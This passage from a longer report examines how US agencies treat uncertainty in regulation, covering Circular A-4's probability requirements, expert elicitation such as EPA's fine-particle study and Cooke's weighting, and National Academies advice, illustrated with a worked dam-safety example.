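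The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy followed with guidance on June 23. Agencies had 60 days to report publicly on how they were carrying it out (OSTP, 2025), which set the deadline at August 22 (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025, *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*). According to the US Treasury Department's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science*, the guidance calls for quantitative measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, error margins or sensitivity analyses. Agencies should also discourage speculative claims and extrapolations well beyond the data, especially in regulation. Estimates of an event that has never happened necessarily go beyond the data, so they fit awkwardly with this guidance.

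Agencies enforce the order internally. A political appointee in each agency oversees the handling of alleged violations, and corrections follow the procedures of the Information Quality Act. The order applies to national security, homeland security, and foreign or military affairs only as far as the agency's head chooses.

### Whether a judgment can be reproducible

Suppose an agency has no records of dam failures and asks seven engineers for the yearly chance that a dam will fail. They answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2 percent. The agency publishes its questions, the evidence it supplied, the engineers' reasons and all seven answers. It takes the average, 0.7 percent, and concludes that the inspection rule passes.

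If the seven answers are data, the result is reproducible, because anyone can average them again and get 0.7 percent. A critic can also see that the median is 0.5 percent, that leaving out the highest answer lowers the average to 0.48 percent, and that the rule fails on either figure. OMB wanted outsiders to be able to make this kind of check. Its 2002 guidelines let agencies exempt original data from the reproducibility test, and OMB wrote that an analytic result should pass if the agency is sufficiently open about its data, assumptions and methods. The peer review bulletin also accepts professional judgment as part of a scientific assessment.

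The answers look different if each engineer's judgment counts as an analysis, with the evidence about the dam as the data, the engineer's reasoning as the method, and the probability as the result. Engineers who studied the same evidence gave probabilities that differed by a factor of twenty, which are hard to call similar results. A second panel might average 0.4 percent and reverse the conclusion. OMB tolerates less imprecision as the stakes rise, so the test would be hardest to pass for the largest risks. The 2025 guidance strengthens this objection because, as the Treasury Department explains it, reproducibility now includes using several methods to confirm or refute a result, which is close to the confirmation that OMB declined to require in 2002.

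Clearly labelled opinions are exempt from the guidelines only until the agency relies on them to support a rule, so the agency cannot solve the problem by calling the answers opinions.

The wording of OMB's 2002 guidelines favours treating the experts' answers as data, since OMB's stated aim was openness and it never required anyone to obtain the same data twice. But openness alone is a weak test of a judgment, because an agency could publish one engineer's guess and anyone could reproduce it by copying the number. Reviewers would have to exclude such a guess under the requirements of objectivity and peer review, by checking how the agency chose its experts, what evidence they saw and whether their reasoning was sound. A cautious agency could also question a second panel and publish both sets of answers. If the courts continue to treat the Act as unenforceable, OIRA will in practice decide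 how much of this an agency must do, because it reviews both the draft rule and the agency's draft replies to requests for correction.

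## The 2003 Circular A-4 and its billion-dollar requirement

OIRA's reviewers judge how a draft rule handles uncertainty mainly against the "Treatment of Uncertainty" section of Circular A-4. OMB issued the circular in 2003, replaced it in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025. The section requires a formal probability analysis for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, but it also lets agencies present scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain. How these two provisions interact largely determines what an agency can do about a disaster whose probability is unknown.

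### From draft to final text

John Graham founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis before running OIRA from 2001 to 2006. In 2002 his office began revising OMB's guidance, in a project he led with a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. OMB's *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2003) contained the draft guidelines and gave the public two months, until April 3, to comment. OMB also asked a group of agency experts to suggest improvements. The final circular appeared in September as an appendix to OMB's *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003). That report had gone through outside peer review and also contains OMB's replies to the comments.

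Most commenters on the probability requirement supported it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, opposed it. It argued that cost-benefit analysis already underestimated benefits and overstated costs, and that many of OIRA's changes would make this worse. It wanted OMB to drop the requirement and adopt the more limited approach in EPA's guidelines. OMB replied that a National Academies panel had just examined EPA's approach in a 2002 report on air pollution rules and had recommended a more demanding one. The panel wanted EPA to move uncertainty from side analyses into its main estimates, using distributions based on "available data and expert judgement". It used EPA's analysis of its standards for vehicle emissions and low-sulphur petrol to illustrate the problem.

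Other critics attacked the $1 billion threshold. The Center for Effective Government complained in *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* that OIRA had never explained this "seemingly arbitrary" figure. Five commenters wanted a lower threshold, possibly $100 million, the level at which agencies must already quantify benefits and costs where feasible. OMB never derived the number, but it answered that the threshold would focus the work on the few rules with the largest effects, and that OMB might extend the requirement once agencies had more practice.

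### Three levels of analysis

The circular lists three approaches in order of difficulty:

- **Qualitative disclosure:** the agency describes in words the main uncertainties in its data and results.
- **Sensitivity analysis:** the agency changes its assumptions, data or methods and reports how the result moves. It can also look for "switch points", the values at which net benefits change sign.
- **Formal probabilistic analysis:** the agency estimates a probability distribution for the rule's benefits and costs.

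For the dam inspections, qualitative disclosure would mean writing that nobody knows the state of the foundations. A sensitivity analysis would show that the rule breaks even at a 0.6 percent yearly chance of failure. A formal analysis would also assign probabilities to the possible answers. If engineers thought there was a 50 percent chance that the true figure was 0.1 percent, a 25 percent chance that it was 0.5 percent and a 25 percent chance that it was 2 percent, the rule's net benefit would have this distribution:

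| Yearly chance of failure | Probability that it is the true figure | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 50 percent | –$25 million |
| 0.5 percent | 25 percent | –$5 million |
| 2 percent | 25 percent | +$70 million |

The expected net benefit is $3.75 million a year, so the rule narrowly passes, even though there is a 75 percent chance that its costs will exceed its benefits. Neither of the simpler approaches would have shown this.

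For rules with annual effects between $100 million and $1 billion, OMB asks for more rigorous methods as the stakes rise, especially if net benefits are close to zero. Simple methods are enough if they show that the conclusion is robust. Above $1 billion, OMB requires formal analysis, and it repeats this requirement after describing each of the two simpler approaches.

The OMB draft applied the requirement to rules with "threshold costs of $1 billion". The final text refers to annual economic effects, which include benefits. In the year to September 2002, EPA issued a rule on recreational vehicles with estimated costs of $192 million a year and benefits of $1.25 billion to $4.8 billion. The final wording covers such a rule, which the draft would have exempted. The change also matters for disasters, because a precaution may cost much less than the loss it could prevent.

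The billion-dollar requirement is also circular, because an agency needs a disaster's probability to find out whether it must do the analysis that would estimate that probability. For a disaster that would cost $5 trillion, a rule that halves the yearly probability has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion a year if the probability starts at 0.1 percent, but only $250 million if it starts at 0.01 percent. OMB gives no instructions for a rule whose plausible estimates lie on both sides of the $1 billion threshold.

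### Simulation and expert judgment as options

OMB describes formal analysis as "possibly using simulation models and/or expert judgment", and gives Delphi methods as an example of expert judgment. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The word "possibly" means that neither Monte Carlo analysis nor an expert panel is compulsory. In its replies to comments, OMB called scenario analysis and Monte Carlo simulation "only two of the available tools". The table above uses three weighted cases and no random draws, which could be enough for a simple rule.

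Several commenters distrusted expert judgment, although an agency with little data has few alternatives to it. One accepted that experts' probabilities were useful in private decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment, but doubted that experts would be candid about public policy when interest groups were pressuring them. OMB agreed that this was a danger but pointed out that it affects every use of expert judgment. It thought agencies could limit the pressure by using several experts and peer review.

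Another commenter wanted agencies to publish each expert's qualifications, publications, past testimony and contracts with interested parties, and to exclude their own employees from serving as experts. OMB agreed that expertise, openness and independence mattered, but postponed detailed rules until agencies had more experience. EPA gained some of that experience a few years later when it studied experts' views on fine particles.

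One commenter feared that OMB's emphasis on distributions would lead agencies to dismiss risks that they could not prove with statistical tests. OMB replied that it did not require statistical significance or certainty before an agency could regulate. It agreed that a best estimate might need both "hard" and "soft" data, "including judgmental probabilities", and added that without a distribution it was unclear how to derive an expected value. This reply is not part of the circular, but it shows that OMB did not mean to restrict agencies to measured frequencies.

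### Worst cases and conservative assumptions

The final circular contains a warning, absent from the February draft, that worst-case or conservative analyses are usually inadequate because they do not show the full distribution of outcomes and an agency cannot calculate an expected net benefit from them. At a 1 percent chance of dam failure, the inspections have an expected benefit of $50 million. An agency that assumed the dam would fail this year without the rule would value them at $5 billion, a hundred times as much.

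OMB applies the same reasoning to protective defaults, such as EPA's assumption that people drink 2 litres of water a day. It calls conservative assumptions incompatible with benefit analysis, whether they come from scientific policy or a precautionary instinct, because they push estimated benefits above the expected value. One commenter had objected to EPA combining several assumptions to produce a low alternative estimate of benefits. Another had complained that the risk estimates from EPA's pesticide programme were implausibly high. OMB noted that both comments seemed to support its move towards formal probability analysis.

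The warning still allows an agency to include a worst case along with its probability, as a correct expected value must. But OMB gives no equivalent warning against omitting rare outcomes, and its advice on summarising a distribution makes them easy to omit. OMB asks for measures such as the mean and median, ranges, and high and low percentiles. For the dam, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the yearly loss are all zero, and only the mean reflects the risk.

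### Risk neutrality

A person is risk-neutral if they care only about the expected value of a gamble and not about how widely its outcomes vary. Most people are not risk-neutral about large losses, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

Consider a household with $200,000 that has a 1 percent chance of losing $150,000. Its expected loss is $1,500. If it considers each halving of its wealth equally bad, whatever the starting point (economists call this logarithmic utility), the most it would pay to remove the risk is the x that solves:

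ln(200,000 − x) = 0.99 × ln(200,000) + 0.01 × ln(50,000)

The household would pay about $2,750, nearly twice the expected loss. If it could lose $190,000 instead, the expected loss would be $1,900 and the household would pay about $5,900, roughly three times the expected loss. The gap widens as the loss approaches everything the household owns, so the assumption of risk neutrality matters most for catastrophes.

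In the February draft, OMB wrote that society might not always be risk-neutral. It explained that a risk-averse person values an uncertain net benefit at less than its expected value, and set no default assumption about risk attitudes. In the final circular, OMB still acknowledged that society may not be risk-neutral, but told agencies to assume in general that it is and to give their reasons if they assume otherwise.

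The draft's explanation covered rules whose own results are uncertain. Risk aversion has the opposite effect on a rule that works like insurance. It makes the rule worth more than its expected value, because its benefits come when people have lost the most. An agency could therefore justify a higher value for preventing a catastrophe, but it would have to make that case itself, since OMB provides no formula or standard degree of risk aversion.

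### Scenarios without probabilities

Before it mentions the $1 billion threshold, the circular allows for cases in which scientific uncertainty is so large that "you can only present discrete alternative scenarios". OMB's example is an environmental effect covered by only a few studies with widely differing results. The agency may then present results from a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. Another part of the circular allows something similar when disagreement among scientists, or lack of knowledge, prevents a "scientifically defensible probability distribution".

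If two groups of engineers disagree about whether the dam's yearly chance of failure is 1 or 0.1 percent, the agency could report a net gain of $20 million at 1 percent and a net loss of $25 million at 0.1 percent, without weighting the two results. The head of the agency would then have to decide without an expected value.

OMB does not say whether this exception applies to rules above $1 billion, but parts of the text suggest that it does not. OMB describes sensitivity analysis as especially valuable when an agency lacks the information for a probabilistic simulation, but immediately adds that the largest rules still need a formal treatment. It evidently considered the problem of missing information and kept the requirement anyway. It also recommends asking experts to fill such gaps.

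On the other hand, the exception has no upper limit, and the largest rules are at least as likely as smaller ones to raise questions that science cannot answer. Publishing a distribution that is not scientifically defensible would also be hard to reconcile with OMB's information-quality guidelines. OMB also softened the wording of the requirement during drafting. In February, it wrote that agencies "must" provide an estimate of the distribution for rules above the threshold. In the corresponding sentence of the final text, it told them to try to provide one, although the circular elsewhere still makes formal analysis mandatory.

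An agency could satisfy both provisions by using formal analysis where it can and scenarios for the rest. For the dam, it could estimate a distribution of repair costs and flood damage under each group's model and publish both results without weighting them. This is probably the best reading because it gives each provision some effect, but it doesn't settle whether the rule passes when the two models produce opposite results.

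In practice, agencies and OIRA have considerable freedom. An agency can justify using a subjective probability by citing the $1 billion requirement and OMB's acceptance of judgmental probabilities, or justify omitting one by citing the scenario exception. OMB has no test for when scientific disagreement is too great to assign probabilities.

### Waiting for better information

When uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, OMB tells agencies to consider doing more research before they regulate. Agencies can include postponing the decision among the alternatives they analyse. The final circular also refers to "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open.

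As an example, strengthening a group of dams might cost $800 million, which nobody could recover afterwards. The work is worth $1.5 billion if the foundations are weak and $300 million if they are sound, and each is equally likely. Acting now has an expected net benefit of:

0.5 × $1,500 million + 0.5 × $300 million − $800 million = $100 million

If a one-year survey would reveal the state of the foundations, the agency could wait and strengthen the dams only if they proved weak. Before counting the costs of the survey and the delay, the expected net benefit of waiting is:

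0.5 × ($1,500 million − $800 million) = $350 million

If the survey and a year's extra risk of failure together cost $50 million, waiting is worth $300 million, which is $200 million more than acting at once. If they cost more than $250 million, the agency should act now. OMB wants agencies to treat the value of the flexibility they lose by acting immediately as a cost. An agency that goes ahead without more research should explain why the information would have cost more than it was worth, counting any harm people would suffer during the delay.

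The circular's example of an irreversible cost is an investment that a company cannot recover, but a disaster can be irreversible too. If a dam fails during the survey year, it can no longer be strengthened, so acting early can also keep options open. OMB tells agencies to analyse the harm that delay may do to health, safety and the environment, but does not mention the option value of acting early. OMB's argument for waiting also depends on time reducing the uncertainty, which may not happen for an event that has never occurred.

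### Catastrophes and benefits without numbers

The section on uncertainty has no provision specific to rare catastrophes. It does not define them, set a probability below which an agency may ignore them, or explain how to treat a small chance of an enormous loss when that chance is disputed. Legal Planet criticized the guidance as vague on this point and described a proposal that draws on the federal regulation for environmental impact statements. Unlike Circular A-4, that regulation, as it stood in 2022, required agencies to consider catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture.

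OMB says agencies should describe the nature, timing, likelihood and location of benefits they cannot quantify, list them in a table and highlight the most important. If these benefits are likely to matter to the decision, the agency should carry out a break-even analysis, which shows how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. Agencies later relied on this method for counterterrorism rules.

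These instructions best suit effects that are hard to measure or price. OMB's examples include protecting landscapes and privacy, nurturing families and preventing the extinction of species. With a catastrophe, the agency may have a good estimate of the damage and lack only its probability. The total then omits the benefit of preventing it, however large the damage would be. NRDC had warned that anything an agency could not quantify and price "tends to fall out of the equation entirely". OMB replied that Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to consider such effects anyway, but agencies judge how much weight to give them.

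### Jaffe and Stavins on the value of formal analysis

In *On the value of formal assessment of uncertainty in regulatory analysis*, the economists Judson Jaffe and Robert Stavins (2007) examined what the new requirement could add. They found that agencies had rarely used formal methods such as Monte Carlo analysis in their RIAs, although other fields had long used them. They published a first version of the study in September 2004, a year after the circular.

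Stavins summarised the argument in *What Baseball Can Teach Policymakers*, a 2005 column in The Environmental Forum. Regulatory impact analyses give most prominence to single figures that look precise, which hide the uncertainty and can obscure the trade-offs between options. A formal uncertainty analysis provides the missing context and helps to show which research is most worth funding. It can also change the central estimate. For example, if a river is equally likely to reach 4 or 6 metres and a dam overflows at 5.5 metres, an analysis based on the average height of 5 metres will predict no damage, while half the draws in a simulation will produce a flood.

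Jaffe and Stavins tested Monte Carlo analysis on EPA's 2004 Nonroad Diesel Rule, which limited pollution from machinery such as tractors and bulldozers, and compared it with the methods agencies typically use in RIAs. The rule suited the test because each step of the calculation depends on the one before it. EPA had to estimate emissions, then air quality, then illness and deaths, and finally the value people place on avoiding them. For the final rule, EPA reused the air-quality modelling from the proposal, so any error carried over into the estimated benefits.

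EPA expected the rule to produce benefits of about $80 billion a year by 2030, at a cost of about $2 billion. Even large errors in these estimates would be unlikely to reverse the decision to regulate. A probability distribution would be more useful for choosing how strict to make the rule, or for deciding which of the four steps to study further. A distribution would also matter more for a rule like the dam inspections, where the expected net benefit is close to zero.

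Stavins argued that a Monte Carlo analysis takes little extra effort, because EPA already collects most of the data for its regulatory impact analyses and ordinary spreadsheet software can run the simulation. That is plausible for air pollution, but an agency without such data would first have to get the input distributions from experts, which would take far longer than running the simulation.

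## Expert elicitation and agency compliance after 2003

In an expert elicitation, analysts interview specialists about a question that the available data do not settle and turn their judgments into probabilities. Circular A-4 recommends the technique for filling gaps in an uncertainty analysis but does not explain how to carry it out. The usual procedure grew out of the decision theory of the 1950s. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) describes it at length. *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill 2021), a white paper for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists much the same steps.

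### From a question to a distribution

The analysts first define the quantity precisely enough that someone who knew every past and future fact could state its value without asking what the question meant. They call this requirement the clairvoyance test. EPA gives the example of a homeowner who asks a clairvoyant for the average concentration of lead in the soil at home. The clairvoyant has to ask whether "at home" means within the property's legal boundary, how deep to go, whether to include soil under paving, and whether to count the moisture in the soil. Similarly, the chance that a dam will "fail" is vague until the agency decides whether a leak that floods one field counts.

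The analysts must also decide whether to ask one question or several. They could ask an engineer for the yearly chance that the dam fails. Or they could ask for the yearly chance of a flood above a certain height (say 2 percent) and the chance that such a flood would breach the dam (say 25 percent), and multiply the two to get 0.5 percent. Splitting the question lets hydrologists and structural engineers each answer the part they know best. But research is mixed on whether this improves the answers, and an engineer who expects the dam to fail by slow seepage may reject the split.

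The experts should know the subject, cover the range of respectable opinion and have no financial interest in the result. Analysts often find them by counting publications or by asking published researchers to nominate their peers. Panels are usually small. In an informal survey of 38 elicitations, almost 90 percent used eleven experts or fewer. US law also encourages small panels. Although OMB recommends elicitation, under the Paperwork Reduction Act an agency needs OMB's approval to put the same questions to more than nine people.

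Before the interview, each expert receives the same summary of the evidence and some training. Baxter and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers the interviewer knows, which show experts how often the truth falls outside their ranges. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so interviewers often ask for the highest and lowest plausible values first. Interviewers ask for numbers because people attach very different probabilities to words such as "likely".

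The expert then gives several percentiles, commonly the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th. If an engineer's 5th percentile for the cost of a flood is $2 billion, the engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance the cost will be lower. The interviewer plots the answers, and the expert adjusts them until the curve matches what they believe. The interviewer also records the expert's reasons so a reviewer can compare them with the evidence.

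### Combining the answers

Experts can meet and agree on a single distribution, but a forceful member may dominate the discussion, and the agreed range may be too narrow. If they answer separately, the simplest way to combine their answers is to average them, as the agency did with the seven engineers' estimates of the dam's chance of failure. EPA cites David Keith, who objects to averaging because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

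Roger Cooke proposed in 1991 that analysts weight experts by their performance. Each expert first answers "seed" questions on the same subject, to which the analysts already know the answers. Suppose each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for 20 seed questions. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true answer should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th.

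For one engineer the counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1, which is very close. For another they are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so ranges that should have contained 18 of the true answers contained only 12. Cooke measures the mismatch with a statistic that is zero for a perfect match. For the second engineer it is:

2 × 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45)] ≈ 12.4

A perfectly calibrated expert would perform this badly by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time, so the second engineer's calibration score is 0.006. The first engineer's score is 0.97.

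An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a measure of informativeness, which rises as the ranges get narrower. Even if the second engineer's ranges were twice as informative as the first's, the second engineer would get little more than 1 percent of the first's weight.

Cooke found that this method did better than equal weights and better than weights based on how often other researchers cited each expert. But when Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reviewed the evidence in 1999, they found that simple averages also "tend to perform quite well". They expected averages to remain important in public policy, where it may be hard to justify trusting one expert more than another. Cooke's method also depends on good seed questions, which take time to write. They must resemble the question under study, because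 an engineer who can predict seepage through well-monitored dams may still be a poor judge of hidden cracks.

The choice of weights can decide whether a rule like the one on dam inspections passes, so EPA advises analysts to publish each expert's judgment alongside any combined figure and to show how the result changes under different methods.

### Twelve experts on fine particles

EPA's air quality office has used elicitation since the late 1970s, including in the 1980s to estimate how lead affects children's intelligence. Its most prominent study concerned fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The deaths avoided by reducing these particles made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetized benefits in EPA's studies of the Clean Air Act and its analyses of rules such as those on diesel engines. These totals therefore depended heavily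 on the percentage by which deaths fall for each microgram of particles removed from a cubic metre of air.

In 2002 the National Academies questioned whether the confidence intervals in published studies captured the uncertainty in this number. A confidence interval reflects sampling error, but not, for example, the possibility that something else about polluted cities causes the deaths. EPA hoped that experts would take such doubts into account by weighing several kinds of study together.

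EPA's *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2004) describes a pilot with five experts. EPA ran the pilot with OMB and had a year to finish it, in time for the final Nonroad Diesel Rule. The team therefore chose the experts from two existing National Academies panels and held no workshops. The experts' median estimates for long-term exposure ranged from about zero to 0.7 percent.

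EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) covers the full study. The team selected eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one expert in medicine through peer nominations. It tested the questions on EPA scientists and discussed them with the experts at a workshop in January 2006. The interviews took place between January and April and lasted about eight hours each. The experts first discussed how particles might kill, where the published studies could be wrong and how likely the link was to be causal. They then gave percentiles for how much a one-microgram reduction in PM2.5 would lower annual adult deaths from all causes.

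In June the team showed the experts one another's answers without names. The experts could then revise their answers privately if they gave reasons, but the team did not press them to agree. Four revised their answers, and only one changed his percentiles.

The twelve experts' median estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. Ten experts thought it at least 90 percent likely that particles cause deaths, while the other two put the probability at 70 and 35 percent. Almost all gave wider ranges than the statistical intervals in the most influential studies, which suggests the interviews brought out uncertainty that those intervals did not include.

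The lowest median in the full study equalled the highest in the pilot. EPA attributed the increase mainly to new research, but accepted that the change of panel might have contributed. The increase raises some doubt about whether experts' judgments are reproducible, although judgments should change when the evidence does.

Other researchers also used the results. *Evaluation of the public health impacts of traffic congestion* assumed an effect of 1 percent, which was about the typical expert's median. It was also midway between the results of the two leading research projects, the American Cancer Society studies (0.4 to 0.6 percent) and Harvard's Six Cities Study (1.2 to 1.6 percent).

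### Use in the 2006 air-quality analysis

The twelve distributions were not directly comparable because five experts had included their doubts about causation in their percentiles, while seven had assumed a causal link in theirs and stated their doubts separately. An expert who thinks a causal link is 35 percent likely, and expects an effect of 1 percent if it exists, has an overall expected effect of 0.35 percent. That expert's overall median is zero, because the expert thinks it more likely than not that particles cause no deaths.

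EPA used the results in its 2006 regulatory impact analysis of new air quality standards for fine particles. It calculated the benefits separately with each expert's distribution and with two published studies. Across these fourteen calculations, the central estimates ranged from about 1,200 to 12,700 deaths avoided in 2020. EPA charted the estimates side by side and, as the National Academies had advised, labelled those based on expert judgment.

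The experts' answers supplemented EPA's main estimate, which came from the American Cancer Society data. EPA wrote in its 2011 white paper that its elicitations were mainly a way to improve estimates of risks and benefits, and that it had not used them directly to support a regulatory decision. According to Baxter and colleagues, the particle study later helped EPA choose the main estimate for its 2011 report on the benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act.

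### Objections to the particle study

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarised the comments of six outside reviewers, all of whom praised the work. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that other parts of EPA "would do well to emulate" it. But several reviewers, including Morgan, doubted that all the experts had understood how to combine their uncertainty about causation with their estimates of the effect.

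The reviewers also had reservations about the panel. Warner North wanted it to include at least one well-known sceptic. Douglas Crawford-Brown pointed out that a search based on published papers can miss people who have not published. The panel did include Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who were lead authors on the two studies that EPA had used as benchmarks, so some members were partly judging their own work. EPA found that no single expert changed the combined result by more than 8 percent. This limits how much one person's bias could have affected the result, but the test cannot detect a bias that most of the panel shares.

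Crawford-Brown also argued that subjective judgment should not be the only basis for describing uncertainty. The American Bar Association had objected more broadly in 2003, while OMB was drafting Circular A-4, warning that expert "guesses" could create a false sense of precision where the science is fundamentally uncertain. It wanted agencies to use elicitation sparingly and disclose every use.

EPA answered that every assessment involves judgment, such as choosing a study or discarding an outlying measurement, and that elicitation lets others see and criticize that judgment. This is a good answer for fine particles, because the alternative was to choose one study and report a confidence interval narrower than the evidence warranted, but it is less convincing where there are no studies.

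### When EPA and HHS advise using elicitation

A task force of EPA staff wrote the 2011 white paper to start a discussion within the agency, and it is not official policy. The task force recommended elicitation for problems that are more technical than political, where adequate data will not arrive in time, credible studies or models conflict, and suitable experts are available. It advised against elicitation if plenty of data already point the same way, the answer would not affect the decision, the people affected would not accept the result, or the agency could not afford to do it properly. It added that elicitation may not be worthwhile if the data are too thin for experts to form a judgment.

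An elicitation describes existing knowledge and produces no new measurements. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warned against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. EPA's own elicitations had cost between $200,000 and $2 million, and a careful elicitation takes eight months to two years, sometimes longer. For a rule with annual effects of $1 billion, even $2 million is only 0.2 percent of one year's effects. Time is a bigger obstacle, particularly if a statute or court has set a deadline for the rule.

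Two of the three people who wrote the HHS white paper worked for Industrial Economics, the consultancy that ran EPA's particle studies. In it, Baxter and colleagues consider fairness and public controversy, as well as money, when deciding how much effort a rule's uncertainty analysis deserves. They interpret Circular A-4 as requiring probabilistic analysis for rules above $1 billion.

They also show how such an analysis can mislead. If an analyst has distributions only for the minor inputs, the range of results will look narrow because it leaves out the main uncertainty. The results also depend on the shape chosen for each distribution. In one of their examples, the analyst estimates the deaths a rule would prevent and the value of preventing each one, then tries three common shapes for each distribution. The rule's average net benefit ranges from $175 million to $247 million, and the chance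 that its costs exceed its benefits ranges from 8 to 18 percent. An expert who gives five percentiles leaves the analyst less freedom to choose a shape than one who gives only a range.

### How far agencies comply with Circular A-4

Jaffe and Stavins found that agencies had rarely used formal probability methods before Circular A-4 took effect. In *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher and former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, writes that agencies often ignore several of the circular's requirements. She cites OMB's annual reports to Congress, which show that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some give no figures for benefits.

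This is only indirect evidence of whether agencies meet the requirement for probability distributions, because many of those rules fall below the $1 billion threshold. However, an agency that has not estimated a rule's benefits cannot give a distribution of its net benefits, and agencies that omit benefit estimates are unlikely to be consistently producing distributions, which are harder.

Some agencies carry out probabilistic analysis. Baxter and colleagues describe Monte Carlo simulations by the Food and Drug Administration on the cost of relabelling soy products and on applications to sell new tobacco products. They also describe simulations by the Department of Transportation on safer rail cars for flammable liquids. In other cases, agencies have presented scenarios without probabilities. In 2012, when the Fish and Wildlife Service analysed a plan to protect habitat for the northern spotted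 owl, people disagreed about how officials would apply the rule. The service modelled three outcomes, from minor administrative costs to a large loss of timber, and gave them equal prominence, leaving the decision-maker to judge which was most likely. These examples show that agencies can use the methods in the circular, but not how often they do so.

Robinson is unsure why compliance is poor. Her possible reasons include shortages of data, time and staff, disagreement with the requirements, ignorance of good practice, weak enforcement by OMB, and fear that a full analysis would undermine the policy an administration prefers. More detailed guidance would help only with ignorance of good practice, and only if analysts knew how to apply the guidance.

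Robinson mainly argues that the circular relies on a skill that analysts cannot learn from it. Both the 2003 and 2023 versions state that good analysis depends on "competent professional judgment", not a formula. Analysts develop that judgment through long practice with experienced colleagues, but universities rarely teach cost-benefit analysis in depth, and professional workshops are short. The main regulatory agencies had few experienced economists even before the 2025 staff cuts. Robinson recommends more training, more research funding and a central library of completed analyses, so that teams do not have to start from nothing. She also wants OMB to make it easier to get surveys approved under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which also discourages panels of more than nine experts.

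A shortage of trained staff affects elicitation more than most methods because an elicitation needs people who understand probability and the psychology of judgment as well as the subject. EPA could draw on almost three decades of experience for its particle study, but few other agencies could have done the same.

### Measurable effects and unprecedented events

The particle experts were estimating a quantity that researchers could in principle measure, so later research could show that an expert had been wrong. Because the experts all relied on the same core studies of large groups of people, a critic could trace a disagreement between two of them to how each had read a particular study. Analysts who wanted to use Cooke's method could have written seed questions about other pollutants whose effects are better known.

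Someone who forecasts an event that has never happened has much less evidence to use. EPA does not rule out elicitation in such cases, and notes that it may be the only source of information on nuclear safety or the risk of terrorist attacks. But engineers can divide a reactor accident into a sequence of smaller failures, and they have records for many of the parts. EPA also describes a 1974 study of the possible microbial effects of a landing on Mars, a question on which nobody had data or expected to get any. EPA suggests that the study may have succeeded because the question was technical and few people had a stake in the answer.

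Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. A protocol like EPA's can reduce bias and record experts' reasons in either case, but it cannot show which kind of topic the agency faces. Before relying on a panel's estimate of an AI catastrophe, an agency would have to argue that the members' knowledge of present AI systems gives them a basis for predicting one. It also could not base seed questions on past AI catastrophes, because there have been none.

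## National Academies reports on uncertainty in risk decisions, 1994 to 2017

The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the US government under a charter from Congress. Their reports, written by committees of outside experts, are not binding, but OMB and EPA have often relied on them. OMB cited one to defend Circular A-4's requirement for probability distributions. The committees agreed that agencies should stop presenting risks as single numbers. Several also warned against merging every uncertainty into one distribution.

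### The reports of 1994 and 2002

*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which criticized EPA's default values, asked the agency to state its uncertainties openly and quantify them as far as feasible. The committee made an exception for disagreements between models, suggesting that analysts calculate the remaining uncertainty separately under each model and show the results side by side. The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) reproduces the 1994 warning that combining different models could produce "misleading and perhaps meaningless hybrid risk estimates".

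The two groups of engineers put the dam's yearly chance of failure at 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Weighting their estimates equally gives an expected net loss from the inspections of $2.5 million a year. Neither group believes this figure, and an official who sees only the average cannot tell that the decision depends on which group is right.

Averaging predictions can also cause plain errors, such as forecasting no flood damage because the average predicted river height is below the top of the dam. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the damage under each model and then averaging the damage. The 1994 committee's argument is therefore stronger against averaging predictions than against expected values in general.

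*Estimating the Public Health Benefits of Proposed Air Pollution Regulations* (2002), the report that OMB cited, put more emphasis on combining uncertainties. The committee accepted that analysts could describe some of them only subjectively, but still encouraged EPA to include them in its probabilities. EPA later elicited expert judgments about fine particles.

### OMB's proposed bulletin

In January 2006 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tried to set minimum standards for risk assessments across the government with its *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin*. The bulletin was meant as a companion to Circular A-4 and was based partly on the Information Quality Act. It covered almost any published document that assessed a hazard, whether or not a regulation followed.

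The draft contained seven general standards and nine more for "influential" assessments. Several concerned uncertainty:

- An agency that put a number on a risk had to give a range of plausible estimates.
- If the assessment supported a regulatory analysis, the range had to include a central estimate that neither understated nor overstated the risk.
- An influential assessment also needed a sensitivity analysis and, where feasible, a numerical distribution.

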